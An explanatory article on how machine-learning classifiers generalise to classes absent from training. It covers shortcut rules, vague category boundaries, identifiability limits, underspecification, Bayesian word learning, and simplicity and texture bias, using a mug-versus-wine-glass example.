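# Whether machine-learning models generalise correctly to classes they were never trained on, and how to tell

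## What does it mean to generalise correctly to an unseen class?

In machine learning, a model generalises when it applies what it learned from its training examples to inputs that were not among them. Psychologists use the word similarly. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define it as using previously acquired knowledge to respond to previously unobserved objects. Any useful model has to generalise a little, since no two photographs of a mug are identical. Generalising is harder when the new input belongs to a class that was missing from training, and it is harder still to know whether the model reached a right answer for the right reason.

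Suppose the makers of an image classifier, a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture, want it to recognise drinking vessels. They collect and label a few thousand photographs to use as training data. The pictures labelled "drinking vessel" all show ceramic coffee mugs with handles, full of coffee, on a kitchen counter. The pictures labelled "not a drinking vessel" (the negatives) show empty plates and bowls, which happen to be made of wood and steel and to stand on a dining table. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Somebody then shows the model a wine glass, which appears in none of the training photographs.

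A person knows the answer immediately, but the model's answer depends on which rule it has learned, and several rules classify every training photograph correctly.

| Rule that fits every training photograph | Wine glass on a kitchen counter | Wine glass on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Has a handle | Not a drinking vessel | Not a drinking vessel |
| Is opaque ceramic | Not a drinking vessel | Not a drinking vessel |
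| Stands on a kitchen counter | Drinking vessel | Not a drinking vessel |
| Has a drink in it now | Drinking vessel, if full | Drinking vessel, if full |
| Is for drinking from | Drinking vessel | Drinking vessel |

"Is for drinking from" is the intended rule, the way of sorting that the makers had in mind. The other four are spurious rules, or shortcuts: they fit the training data and depart from the intended rule elsewhere. The counter rule is the most treacherous of them, because it gets the wine glass right in one of the two photographs. It would also accept a toaster. Thalmann and Schulz give a similar case, a network that "recognises" cows only because cows always appear against a green background. (Real networks do not store tidy one-line rules, and a trained model may well blend several of these cues. The table is a simplification.)

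The intended rule is awkward too, because it depends on an object's purpose, and a photograph records shape, colour and surroundings but not purpose. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recounts that Aristotle defined human-made things by their function, so a bed is an object constructed for sleeping. Even a very good vessel classifier therefore relies on visible signs of purpose, such as a hollow of a certain size with a rim that a mouth could fit. Whether it generalises correctly depends on how far those signs still agree with the intended rule on objects outside the training set.

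### Classes, levels and test accuracy

A class is a category that a model has to recognise. Classes can contain other classes, as the superclass "drinking vessel" contains the subclasses "coffee mug" and "goblet". Whether a wine glass belongs to an unseen class therefore depends on the level of classification. If a model was trained on drinking vessels but never on stemware (glasses that stand on a stem), the wine glass belongs to a seen superclass and an unseen subclass. If experimenters excluded stemware from training in order to test the model on it later, stemware is a held-out class.

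The level of a class also affects how far the model has to generalise. *Categorization and Concepts* (Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho) describes studies in which Eleanor Rosch asked people to list the features of things at different levels. Items in an everyday category such as "chair" had far more features in common than items that shared only a broad category such as "furniture". "Drinking vessel" is also a broad category. Mugs look much alike, but a mug and a champagne flute share few visible features beyond being hollow and open at the top.

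Developers usually measure a classifier by its test accuracy. They shuffle the labelled photographs, set some aside, train the model on the rest, and calculate the share of the set-aside photographs it labels correctly. In the mug example, the vessels in the set-aside photographs are also ceramic mugs on kitchen counters, so every rule in the table scores 100%.

A perfect test score is evidence about how the model will do on further photographs from the same distribution, meaning photographs chosen and shot by the same process. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known mathematical treatment, the "probably approximately correct" framework, as analysing whether a model built from a random sample will, in most cases, make few errors on new data from the same distribution. The wine glass is out-of-distribution (OOD),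 meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data, so the test score puts no limit on how often the model will get wine glasses wrong. The paper notes that the theory is less well established for OOD data.

### Five tasks under one name

"Generalising to a new class" can refer to at least five tasks, and the right answer for a given picture depends on the task.

The wine glass above is a new subclass under a known label. The set of labels doesn't change, the model gets no information about stemware, and the correct answer is "drinking vessel". A model that gave this answer for everything would pass a test containing only wine glasses, so generalising correctly must also include not applying that label to objects that aren't for drinking from, such as a flower vase. BREEDS, a family of image benchmarks, measures this kind of generalisation.

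Now suppose the makers add the label "goblet" without any pictures, and only describe it to the model as a drinking vessel with a bowl on a stem and a foot. Researchers call the task of recognising such a class zero-shot recognition. "Drinking vessel" is now too coarse an answer. The model has to label goblets as goblets and not apply the label to mugs or tumblers. The description partly determines what counts as correct, so if it does not specify a material, a silver goblet counts as much as a glass one.

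The makers could instead supply three photographs labelled "goblet". Learning a new label from a few examples is called few-shot learning, which Ilievski and colleagues group with other ways of slightly adapting an existing model to new but similar data. The model generalises correctly here if it applies the label to a fourth goblet, which may not look much like the other three. The mug problem recurs, because if all three goblets hold red wine, the rule "contains red wine" also fits the examples.

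An unseen class can also be a new combination of known factors. Suppose a model must report an object's material and whether it has a handle, but its training data contains only ceramic mugs with handles and glass tumblers without them. A glass mug with a handle is then a new combination, and the model must get both factors right to be correct. If it reports "ceramic" because handles always came with ceramic in training, it has failed, even if it detects handles reliably. Succeeding at this is called compositional generalisation, and people can be very good at it. In an experiment by Jagadish and colleagues, which Thalmann and Schulz describe, participants learned how rewards depended on which response key they pressed. They practised on a straight-line pattern and a repeating pattern separately, and were then remarkably accurate on their first trial with the sum of the two.

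The last of the five is flagging an input as unknown. If a model has only the labels "coffee mug", "plate" and "bowl" and is shown a wine glass, the correct response is "none of these". Open-set recognition is the task of flagging such inputs while still classifying mugs, plates and bowls correctly. Labelling the wine glass "coffee mug" is an error in this task, but the resemblance behind that error, that a wine glass is more like a mug than like a plate, is what a model needs when the available label is "drinking vessel".

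A claim that a model "generalises to unseen classes" means little unless the reader knows which labels were available and what the model was given about the new class. Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence of good results on the others, and might even indicate worse performance at flagging unknowns.

### Correct by whose standard?

Suppose a different team had collected the same photographs to find kitchenware that can hang from a hook. The handle rule would then be the intended one, and a model would be right to reject the wine glass. Whether the same model generalises correctly from the same photographs therefore depends on the purpose. OECS traces this view of categories to the psychologist William James, who held that the essence of a category is whichever properties matter most for one's current purposes.

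In practice, evaluators often use the list of labels as a substitute for the purpose, and it is sometimes a poor one. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) reports an example from an earlier generation of vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The testers showed GPT-4V and LLaVA an image of a decorated mug and asked each to choose from a list of labels. GPT-4V answered "coffee cup" with confidence 1, and LLaVA answered "mug" with confidence 0.9. The testers marked both answers incorrect because the dataset's label was "cup". Both models seem to have recognised the object, so the test item measured whether they agreed with the dataset's choice among near-synonyms.

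An expert could settle such a case for some categories. Hampton, in *Concepts and Natural Language*, contrasts words like "gold", where most people accept that a chemist could correct them, with words like "furniture" and "phone". Neither facts about the world nor an authority fixes the meaning of "furniture", which stays roughly stable because speakers keep adjusting to one another. Hampton also describes a study by Kalish, who asked people to imagine two zoo visitors disagreeing about what kind of creature is in a cage, and to judge whether one of them must be wrong. People leaned towards treating kinds of animal as matters of fact and kinds of human-made object as matters of opinion, though a substantial minority thought that even kinds of animal could be a matter of opinion.

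Cups and goblets are human-made, so the standard for a vessel classifier has to come from common usage or from somebody's decision. Societies make such decisions when they need a precise boundary, as in Hampton's example of drink-driving law, which replaces the vague "under the influence" with a measured concentration of alcohol in the blood. A written labelling guide can set a precise boundary for "cup". Without one, the classifier's makers are relying on common usage, which has vague boundaries.

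### Where a cup stops being a cup

The classic evidence on those edges comes from experiments the linguist William Labov published in 1973, in which people named drawings of containers. The drawings varied in width and height, so that some were plainly cups or bowls and others were in between. Labov also varied the setting by asking people to imagine coffee, food or flowers in the container.

People agreed about the typical shapes but were highly inconsistent about intermediate ones, such as a container too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup, according to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021). Course notes from the University of Illinois say that the relative probability of "cup" and "bowl" changed gradually with the proportions of the drawing. Imagining food in the container made "bowl" more likely, and imagining flowers could lead people to call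 a container of ambiguous shape a "vase". Labov concluded that the categories of language are neither discrete nor invariant, according to Sassoon's (2004) review of the anthology *Fuzzy Grammar*. Even the features that might be used to define a category vary by degree. Taylor's *Linguistic Categorization* (2003) notes that a handle can be anything from a full loop to a little stub.

Labov went on to write a definition of "cup" with the vagueness built in, which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout, reprints. It applies to round containers. Let *r* be the amount by which the ratio of depth to width differs from 1. Each cup-like feature that is present adds a positive amount to a threshold, *r*<sub>b</sub>. The features are:

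- one handle
- opaque vitreous material (glazed ceramic, say)
- use for food, for liquid food, and for hot liquid food, which count separately
- a saucer
- a tapering shape
- a circular cross-section

If *r* is no greater than *r*<sub>b</sub>, people call the thing a cup. Between *r*<sub>b</sub> and an outer limit *r*<sub>t</sub>, they call it a cup with probability

(*r*<sub>t</sub> − *r*) / (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>b</sub>),

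which falls steadily from 1 to 0. Some invented numbers show how it works. Take a vessel whose depth is 0.4 times its width, so that *r* is 0.6, and set the outer limit at 0.8. If its features add up to a threshold of 0.4, the probability of "cup" is 0.2/0.4, or one half. Break off the handle, let the threshold drop to 0.3, and the probability falls to 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

Two of Labov's features, the handle and the opaque ceramic, also appear as spurious rules in the table above. A handle is good evidence that something is a cup, but poor evidence about whether it is a drinking vessel. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the class in question, because the same cue can be a legitimate part of the rule for a subclass and a shortcut for its superclass.

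A model whose answer changes with the context has not necessarily learned a shortcut. Labov's participants were competent speakers of the language, and they took the flowers in a container into account when naming it. Flowers are a sign of what somebody is using the container for, while the counter underneath it mostly is not.

Category boundaries are vague even for a single person. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* also describes work by McCloskey and Glucksberg, who had the same people judge category membership twice, some weeks apart, and found them highly inconsistent on the borderline items. The boundaries may also differ between languages, which is why Pavlenko and Malt (2010), in *Kitchen Russian*, could study Russian–English bilinguals through how they named common household objects. Andersen (1975), in *Cups and glasses*, hypothesised that a child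 first applies "cup" too broadly, with a sharp boundary based on one or two visible properties, and only later learns that the boundary is vague. A classifier that identifies cups by their handles alone would be in much the same position as a child at that first stage.

A model that says a wine glass is not a drinking vessel is wrong, even though the category has fuzzy edges, because a wine glass is a clear case. People would probably split on other objects, such as a footed ice-cream dish, and an answer key with a single right label for the dish would mark many of them wrong. For items like that, it is fairer to compare the model's output with the split itself. If half of the people asked say "drinking vessel", the ideal output is a probability of about one half for that label.

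## Why can the training examples not settle which rule is right?

If every photograph comes from the same kitchen and the same dining table, the makers of the vessel classifier cannot rule out the shortcuts by collecting more photographs or by analysing the existing ones more cleverly.

The team that wants drinking vessels and the team that wants kitchenware to hang from a hook would give these photographs identical labels, so no procedure can reliably tell from the labelled photographs which team labelled them. A procedure without randomness gives the same answer for both teams, so it is wrong about one of them. A procedure that randomly answers "drinking vessels" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time about the first team and 30% of the time about the second. No procedure can be right more than 50% of the time about both teams, and a million more photographs of the same sort would not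 change that.

Statisticians say that the intended rule is not identifiable from such data. A model may still learn that rule, but the labels alone cannot explain why it does.

### Rules that almost agree

Two rules seldom agree on every example. In a large enough collection, a few mugs will have lost their handles, and the two teams will label those differently. But real labels contain mistakes, which can hide a small disagreement. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculated how much a small disagreement helps to identify the right rule when the labels are noisy.

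Aguilar and colleagues consider rules that give each input a number. In the mug example, the labels could be ratings between 0 and 1 of how good an example of a drinking vessel each object is. Two rules are observationally equivalent to within ε on the window, their term for the training range, if the root-mean-square difference between the rules' outputs over the training distribution is at most ε. The definition does not limit how much the rules can differ outside the window.

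Now suppose that one of the two rules is the true one, and that somebody has to say which after seeing *n* labelled examples. Each label is the true rule's output plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that reads the examples and names a rule. Its chance of being right may depend on which rule is true, so take the worse case. Aguilar and colleagues prove that this chance is at most

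Φ(*t*/2), where *t* = √*n* · ε / σ.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*, so Φ(0) is one half and Φ approaches 1 as *z* grows. *t* is a signal-to-noise ratio. The total distance between the two rules' predictions grows with each example and is about √*n* · ε over *n* examples, while the noise along the line joining the two sets of predictions stays at σ. The best possible test chooses the rule whose predictions are closer to the labels. It is wrong when noise moves the labels past the halfway point between the two sets of predictions, which is why the formula divides by two.

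Say the two rules typically differ by 0.01, and individual raters scatter around the true rating with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Gap between the rules, ε | Examples, *n* | *t* | Best possible chance of naming the right rule, in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | about 60% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.6 | about 79% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5 | about 99% |
| 0 | any number | 0 | 50% |

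With 100 examples, even an ideal test does little better than a coin toss, but with 10,000 the bound hardly constrains it. Enough data can therefore separate nearly identical rules despite the noise, though halving ε quadruples the number of examples needed. When the rules agree exactly on the training distribution, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for every *n*, as it was for the two teams.

If the two rules agree on every training input, the training data can't decide between them, even when the labels have no noise. With noiseless labels, a single training input on which they differ would be enough to decide. Noise extends the problem to rules that only almost agree.

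The bound applies to any method of choosing a rule that uses only data from the window, including comparing accuracy on held-out examples and cross-validation (repeatedly setting aside a different part of the training data and testing on it). Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is a classical technique for testing between two hypotheses. Their contribution is to apply it to predictions outside the training range. The theorem also makes the learner's task easier than it is in practice, since it assumes there are only two candidate rules, both known in advance.

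### The same network with different inputs

Aguilar and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the sine wave. The training data were 128 noiseless points covering one full wave, from −π to π, and the test covered the next wave, from π to 3π. They ran the same network with either the raw number *x* or the pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) as input. The pair, called Fourier inputs, places *x* on a circle, so values 2π apart land on the same point.

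Both versions had an average error of 0.3% inside the training range, relative to the average size of the true values. Outside it, the error was still 0.3% with Fourier inputs but 155.9% with raw inputs. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 100%.

The Fourier version had a large advantage because one of its two inputs was the answer. More generally, the input format builds in the assumption that the curve repeats. Every test point lands on a part of the circle that the training points already covered, so the network never has to go beyond familiar inputs. The assumption happened to be true, but a polynomial made of five odd powers of *x* also stays very close to the sine wave between −π and π, then diverges sharply from it. If that polynomial had been the true curve, the Fourier network's predictions outside that range would have been wrong by 99.8%.

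The raw version levelled off, following neither curve. When Aguilar and colleagues trained it on points from the polynomial, it made nearly the same errors as before, about 154% against the sine wave and 100% against the polynomial. A network can thus fit the training range almost perfectly and, outside that range, follow none of the rules its designers had in mind.

These experiments show that, in practice, a low error inside the training range is a poor guide to the error outside it. They don't demonstrate the theorem, because its bound constrains nothing without noise. A person who had narrowed the choice to the sine and the polynomial could tell them apart from the training points, because the two curves differ slightly there.

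### Examples just past the boundary

When two rules agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, examples from where they differ help far more to tell them apart than further examples from the middle of the window. Suppose the gap between the rules grows by at least *r* for each unit of distance past the edge of the window. Over a strip of width δ just outside the edge, the typical (root-mean-square) gap is then at least *r*δ/√3. Once δ reaches √3·ε/*r*, this gap is at least ε, the largest the typical gap could be inside the window, and widening the strip further makes the rules easier to tell apart.

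Aguilar and colleagues tested this on the sine wave with a little noise. They fitted four candidate rules to 200 points between −π and 0: a Fourier rule, two polynomials and a straight line. When they chose by cross-validation within that range, they picked the Fourier rule in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. When they chose the rule with the lowest error on 100 points between 0 and π, they picked the Fourier rule every time.

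That second range is as wide as the training range, so "boundary" is a loose name for it. When Aguilar and colleagues narrowed it to 0.6% of the training range, the method was right only 57% to 69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. At 5% of the range, with 100 points, it was right 90% of the time, and at 20% about 99%. A narrow strip therefore works if it is wide enough for the difference between the rules to be detectable despite the noise.

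A looser version of the idea applies to photographs, although they have no single boundary to cross. A photograph of a handleless beaker, labelled "drinking vessel", counts against the handle rule. An empty mug on a lawn, with the same label, counts against both the counter rule and the rule that a vessel must have a drink in it. These pictures would eliminate some rules that get wine glasses wrong, even though none of them shows a wine glass. They wouldn't eliminate every such rule ("is hollow and about the size of a fist" fits all of them), and somebody has to think of the rival rules before they can take photographs that distinguish between them.

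### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Many models can fit the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much it matters for the kinds of model that companies deploy. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

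They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut does improve accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use it, and every training run would probably learn the same defect. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule and the shortcut score equally well, and arbitrary details of training may determine which one the model learns.

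For example, in the standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 has an early growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so early case counts fit both equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be sick at the peak of the first disease, and under 5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure started.

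For image classifiers, the researchers used ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger dataset, to ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then stress-tested all the models on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar classes of object in unusual positions and settings.

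| Average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary pictures. On pixelated pictures, the performance of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures at best weakly predicted its accuracy on the degraded pictures.

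The ObjectNet row needs a more cautious reading. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, while the copies differed from one another by a fraction of a point. Those differences were larger than chance would produce, but nearly all of the drop was common to every copy. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models, so their method can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they learned the intended rule, because they may all be biased towards the same shortcut. Disagreement is more informative, which is why training several models can help to expose rival rules.

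D'Amour and colleagues' medical example is closer to the problem of an unseen class. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random starting values. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, they compared the predicted probability of disease with how often patients actually had it. The two copies gave nearly the same results on the four familiar camera types but clearly different results on the fifth.

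D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned a profession, the correlation between a model's scores and the share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

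### How people learn a word from three examples

Children face much the same problem when they learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Children as young as two nevertheless make good guesses from a few examples, usually without anyone telling them what isn't a dog.

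Xu and Tenenbaum point out that one traditional explanation of how children learn words is incomplete. It holds that children never consider bizarre meanings, and eliminate any others that conflict with what they hear. But "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are all natural meanings, and every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, so no number of Dalmatians will contradict any of the three. The same is true of coffee mugs, which fit both "coffee mug" and "drinking vessel".

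One answer uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some examples is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of those examples if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). *Visual Concept Learning*, by Jia, Abbott and colleagues, gives a formula for the likelihood. If a word covers |*h*| kinds of thing and each example is drawn at random from among them, each kind has a probability of 1/|*h*| of turning up each time, and *n* examples have a probability of (1/|*h*|)<sup>*n*</sup>. Smaller categories therefore give a higher probability to the examples they cover, which psychologists call the size principle.

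Suppose that "mug" covers 10 kinds of object and "drinking vessel" covers 50, including those 10. A learner hears a new word for three objects, and all three are mugs. The probability of drawing those particular kinds is (1/10)³ if the word means "mug" and (1/50)³ if it means "drinking vessel". The examples therefore favour "mug" by 5³, or 125 to 1, whereas a single mug would have favoured it by only 5 to 1. Even a learner who had started out thinking "drinking vessel" 25 times as likely would now favour "mug" by 5 to 1. If the word meant any drinking vessel, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be mugs.

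People do show this pattern. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) summarises Xu and Tenenbaum's finding that people often extended a new label to other dogs after seeing it applied to one Dalmatian, but did so less after seeing it applied to three. Neural networks don't automatically reason this way. To reproduce the narrowing, Peterson and colleagues wrote the number of examples into the formula that turned their network's measurements into answers. Jia and colleagues added the Bayesian calculation on top of ordinary image classifiers, because the vision systems of the time generalised poorly from a few positive examples.

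The calculation depends on how somebody chose the examples. The 125 to 1 assumes that they came at random from everything the word covers, which psychologists call strong sampling. If the photographer instead went to a cupboard containing only mugs, each kind of mug had a 1 in 10 chance of turning up whatever the word means, so three mugs favour neither meaning.

Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, tested whether people take into account how examples were chosen. They repeated an experiment in which people see three labelled examples of the same narrow kind. In one condition a teacher who knows the word picks all three, and in the other the learners pick two of them without knowing what the word means. The examples are the same, but the teacher's should lead to a narrower interpretation. The original experiment had found a very large effect in 14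 adults. Across five new experiments, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller, so people seem to be sensitive to how examples are chosen, though perhaps not very.

The vessel classifier's photographs show a cupboard of mugs. A learner that wrongly assumed strong sampling would become more certain of "mug" with every new picture, and after a thousand pictures the odds would be 5<sup>1000</sup> to 1. Nothing in the pictures would reveal that its assumption about the photographer was false. In the Bayesian account, people can reach a sensible answer from very little data because they add two things that the examples don't contain, a prior and a belief about where the examples came from.

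### Does assuming simplicity or smoothness solve the problem?

One objection is that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever learn anything from examples, yet people and machines obviously do. There is an argument of this kind. Suppose a model has never seen a wine glass, a tumbler or a vase. There are eight ways to label the three objects "vessel" or "not a vessel", and if all eight are equally likely, any set of predictions will on average be half right. The mathematician David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. It states that, averaged over every possible way of labelling the world, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training set.

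Aguilar and colleagues accept the usual reply to Wolpert's theorem, which is that not all labellings are equally likely, but they argue that it doesn't affect their own result. Similar objects tend to have similar labels, and simple rules are more often true than complicated ones. Such assumptions link unseen inputs to seen ones, but even a reasonable assumption can't determine which of two curves is right if both satisfy it. The sine wave and its polynomial double are both perfectly smooth, and both have short formulas. They typically differ by 0.0016 between −π and π, and by about 230 between π and 3π.

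Smoothness mostly helps to fill the gaps between training examples. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens outside the range of those examples in networks built from a common component called the ReLU. Such a network approximates a curve by joining many short straight pieces, and more data helps it place the joints. Past the last joint, it continues in a straight line indefinitely. That continuation is about as smooth and simple as possible, but it is wrong unless the true rule is also straight there.

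Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples can settle the matter, but it may select the wrong rule. "Has a handle" is arguably a simpler rule about photographs than "is for drinking from". Which rule is simplest also depends on how the rules are written. The sine wave is a single term when curves are written as sums of waves, but an endless sum when they are written in powers of *x*, where the polynomial needs only five terms. Neural networks do favour some rules over others, including simple ones, but the rules they favour may not be the intended ones.

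The objection is partly right, because a strong enough assumption does remove the ambiguity, and if it is also true, the model generalises correctly. Rocha and colleagues report a case in which a model that had found the exact rule could settle 56.3% of queries far from the training data, while groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries. People who know something about how their data arose can often supply such an assumption. In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. On new images from those hospitals, it ranked a random tumour image above a random healthy one 99.8% of the time, but at a hospital absent from training the figure was only 75.4%. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and after the researchers converted every image to a common set of stain colours, the figure at the unseen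 hospital rose to 98.4%. A simpler colour correction, which used no knowledge of the chemistry, did just as well.

However, choosing a model by its fit to the training range can favour a nearly correct assumption over the correct one. In a harder version of the sine experiment, with several repeating inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network Fourier inputs whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error was half that of a network with the correct frequency inside the training range, but about 30 times as large outside it.

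## What decides which rule a network learns?

Several rules fit the mug photographs, so something besides the labels must decide which rule, or blend of rules, the model uses. Machine-learning researchers call this the learner's inductive bias. In a neural network, it depends on how easily training picks up each cue, how the network is built, what training rewards and what the network learned earlier. The choice of photographs matters too, since a shortcut that works on every picture from one kitchen will fail on some pictures from fifty kitchens. Developers control most of these influences, so they can try to steer a network towards the intended rule.

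### Cues that are easy to learn

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns a spurious rule. A common explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to use the simplest cues that reduce the training error. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The digit alone was enough to work out the label, and the photograph alone was nearly enough. Four widely used networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their outputs. One of the four got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone, so it could learn from them but didn't when an easier cue was available.

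An easy cue can keep a network from learning harder ones, partly because of how the training algorithm adjusts the network. With the usual measure of error, each photograph pushes up the network's score for the correct label with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network currently gives that label. If the network is guessing between two labels, the push is 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised *p* to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so further training on that photograph does little to teach the network harder cues.

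*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks often relied on a few broad, smooth patterns in an image even though the fine detail predicted the labels better. Once a network started learning from the broad patterns, the fine detail had little influence on its updates.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that a network's use of a cue depends on both its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). In the mug photographs, the counter, the handle and the purpose are all perfectly predictive, so availability determines which one the network uses. A network could detect the counter from almost any corner of the picture, whereas recognising that a mug is for drinking from means combining its size, its hollow and its rim.

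A few photographs that contradict the shortcut can have a large effect. Suppose that 990 photographs out of 1,000 fit the counter rule and 10 don't. At first every photograph pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the exceptions supply 1% of the total push. Once the network has learned the counter rule, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the 990 photographs and 0.01 on the exceptions. The 990 then supply 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 and the exceptions supply 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the exceptions now account for half of the total.

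*When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that this shift can be enough for a capable network to overcome its simplicity bias. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe a worse outcome, in which the network effectively memorises the exceptions and keeps the shortcut for everything else. Adding exceptions therefore creates pressure to learn another rule but doesn't guarantee that the new rule is the intended one. The original mug photographs contain no exceptions, so they create no such pressure.

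### When more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy into a numerical prediction. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels for *N* photographs that they already have, in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a rule, and then whatever extra information the recipient needs to recover the labels the rule doesn't predict perfectly. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost is

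*L* + *N* · *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per photograph caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. A shortcut has a small *L* and a larger *D*. If the intended rule is more complex but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper choice once *N* exceeds

(*L*<sub>intended</sub> − *L*<sub>shortcut</sub>) / (*D*<sub>shortcut</sub> − *D*<sub>intended</sub>).

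Suppose the counter rule takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 1,100. If some mugs stand on tables, the counter rule might waste 0.2 bits per photograph while the intended rule wastes none. The switch to the intended rule then comes at 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 photographs. If exceptions are so rare that the counter rule wastes only 0.02 bits per photograph, the switch comes at 50,000. If there are no exceptions, the counter rule wastes nothing and the switch never comes.

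Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was above or below 5, and the digit's colour was an easy but less reliable clue. Networks trained on small datasets used the colour, and those trained on larger ones used the shape. Across the versions of the task tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually.

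More data of the same kind can also make a network less reliable, because after removing one shortcut it can introduce a more complicated one. In another version of the task, each image carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. A network that memorised the patterns could predict the training labels better than one that read only the digits. Networks relied on the digits most at intermediate dataset sizes, and less once they had enough data to learn the watermarks. Larger banks of patterns delayed this change.

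In these experiments, "simple" means quick to learn. Marty and colleagues estimate *L* from the excess error a network accumulates before it has learned the rule. Simplicity therefore depends on the network, and a rule that looks trivial can be hard for a particular network to learn.

In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) divided ten classes of small photographs into two groups of five. They added a fourth set of values to each picture's red, green and blue values, containing a pattern that revealed the group. A linear rule, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results, could read this pattern. A basic network with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer always used the pattern. But two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, used it only when it was arranged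 in certain ways. For other arrangements, they relied entirely on the photographs, even though this made them less accurate and required a much more complicated rule.

Networks tend to learn simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias, but it is hard to predict from this which cue a network will use without also knowing which cues are simple for its architecture.

### The dispute over texture and shape

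Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are well suited to finding small local details. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether these networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. One CNN, ResNet-50, gave the cat picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

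Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The share for three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

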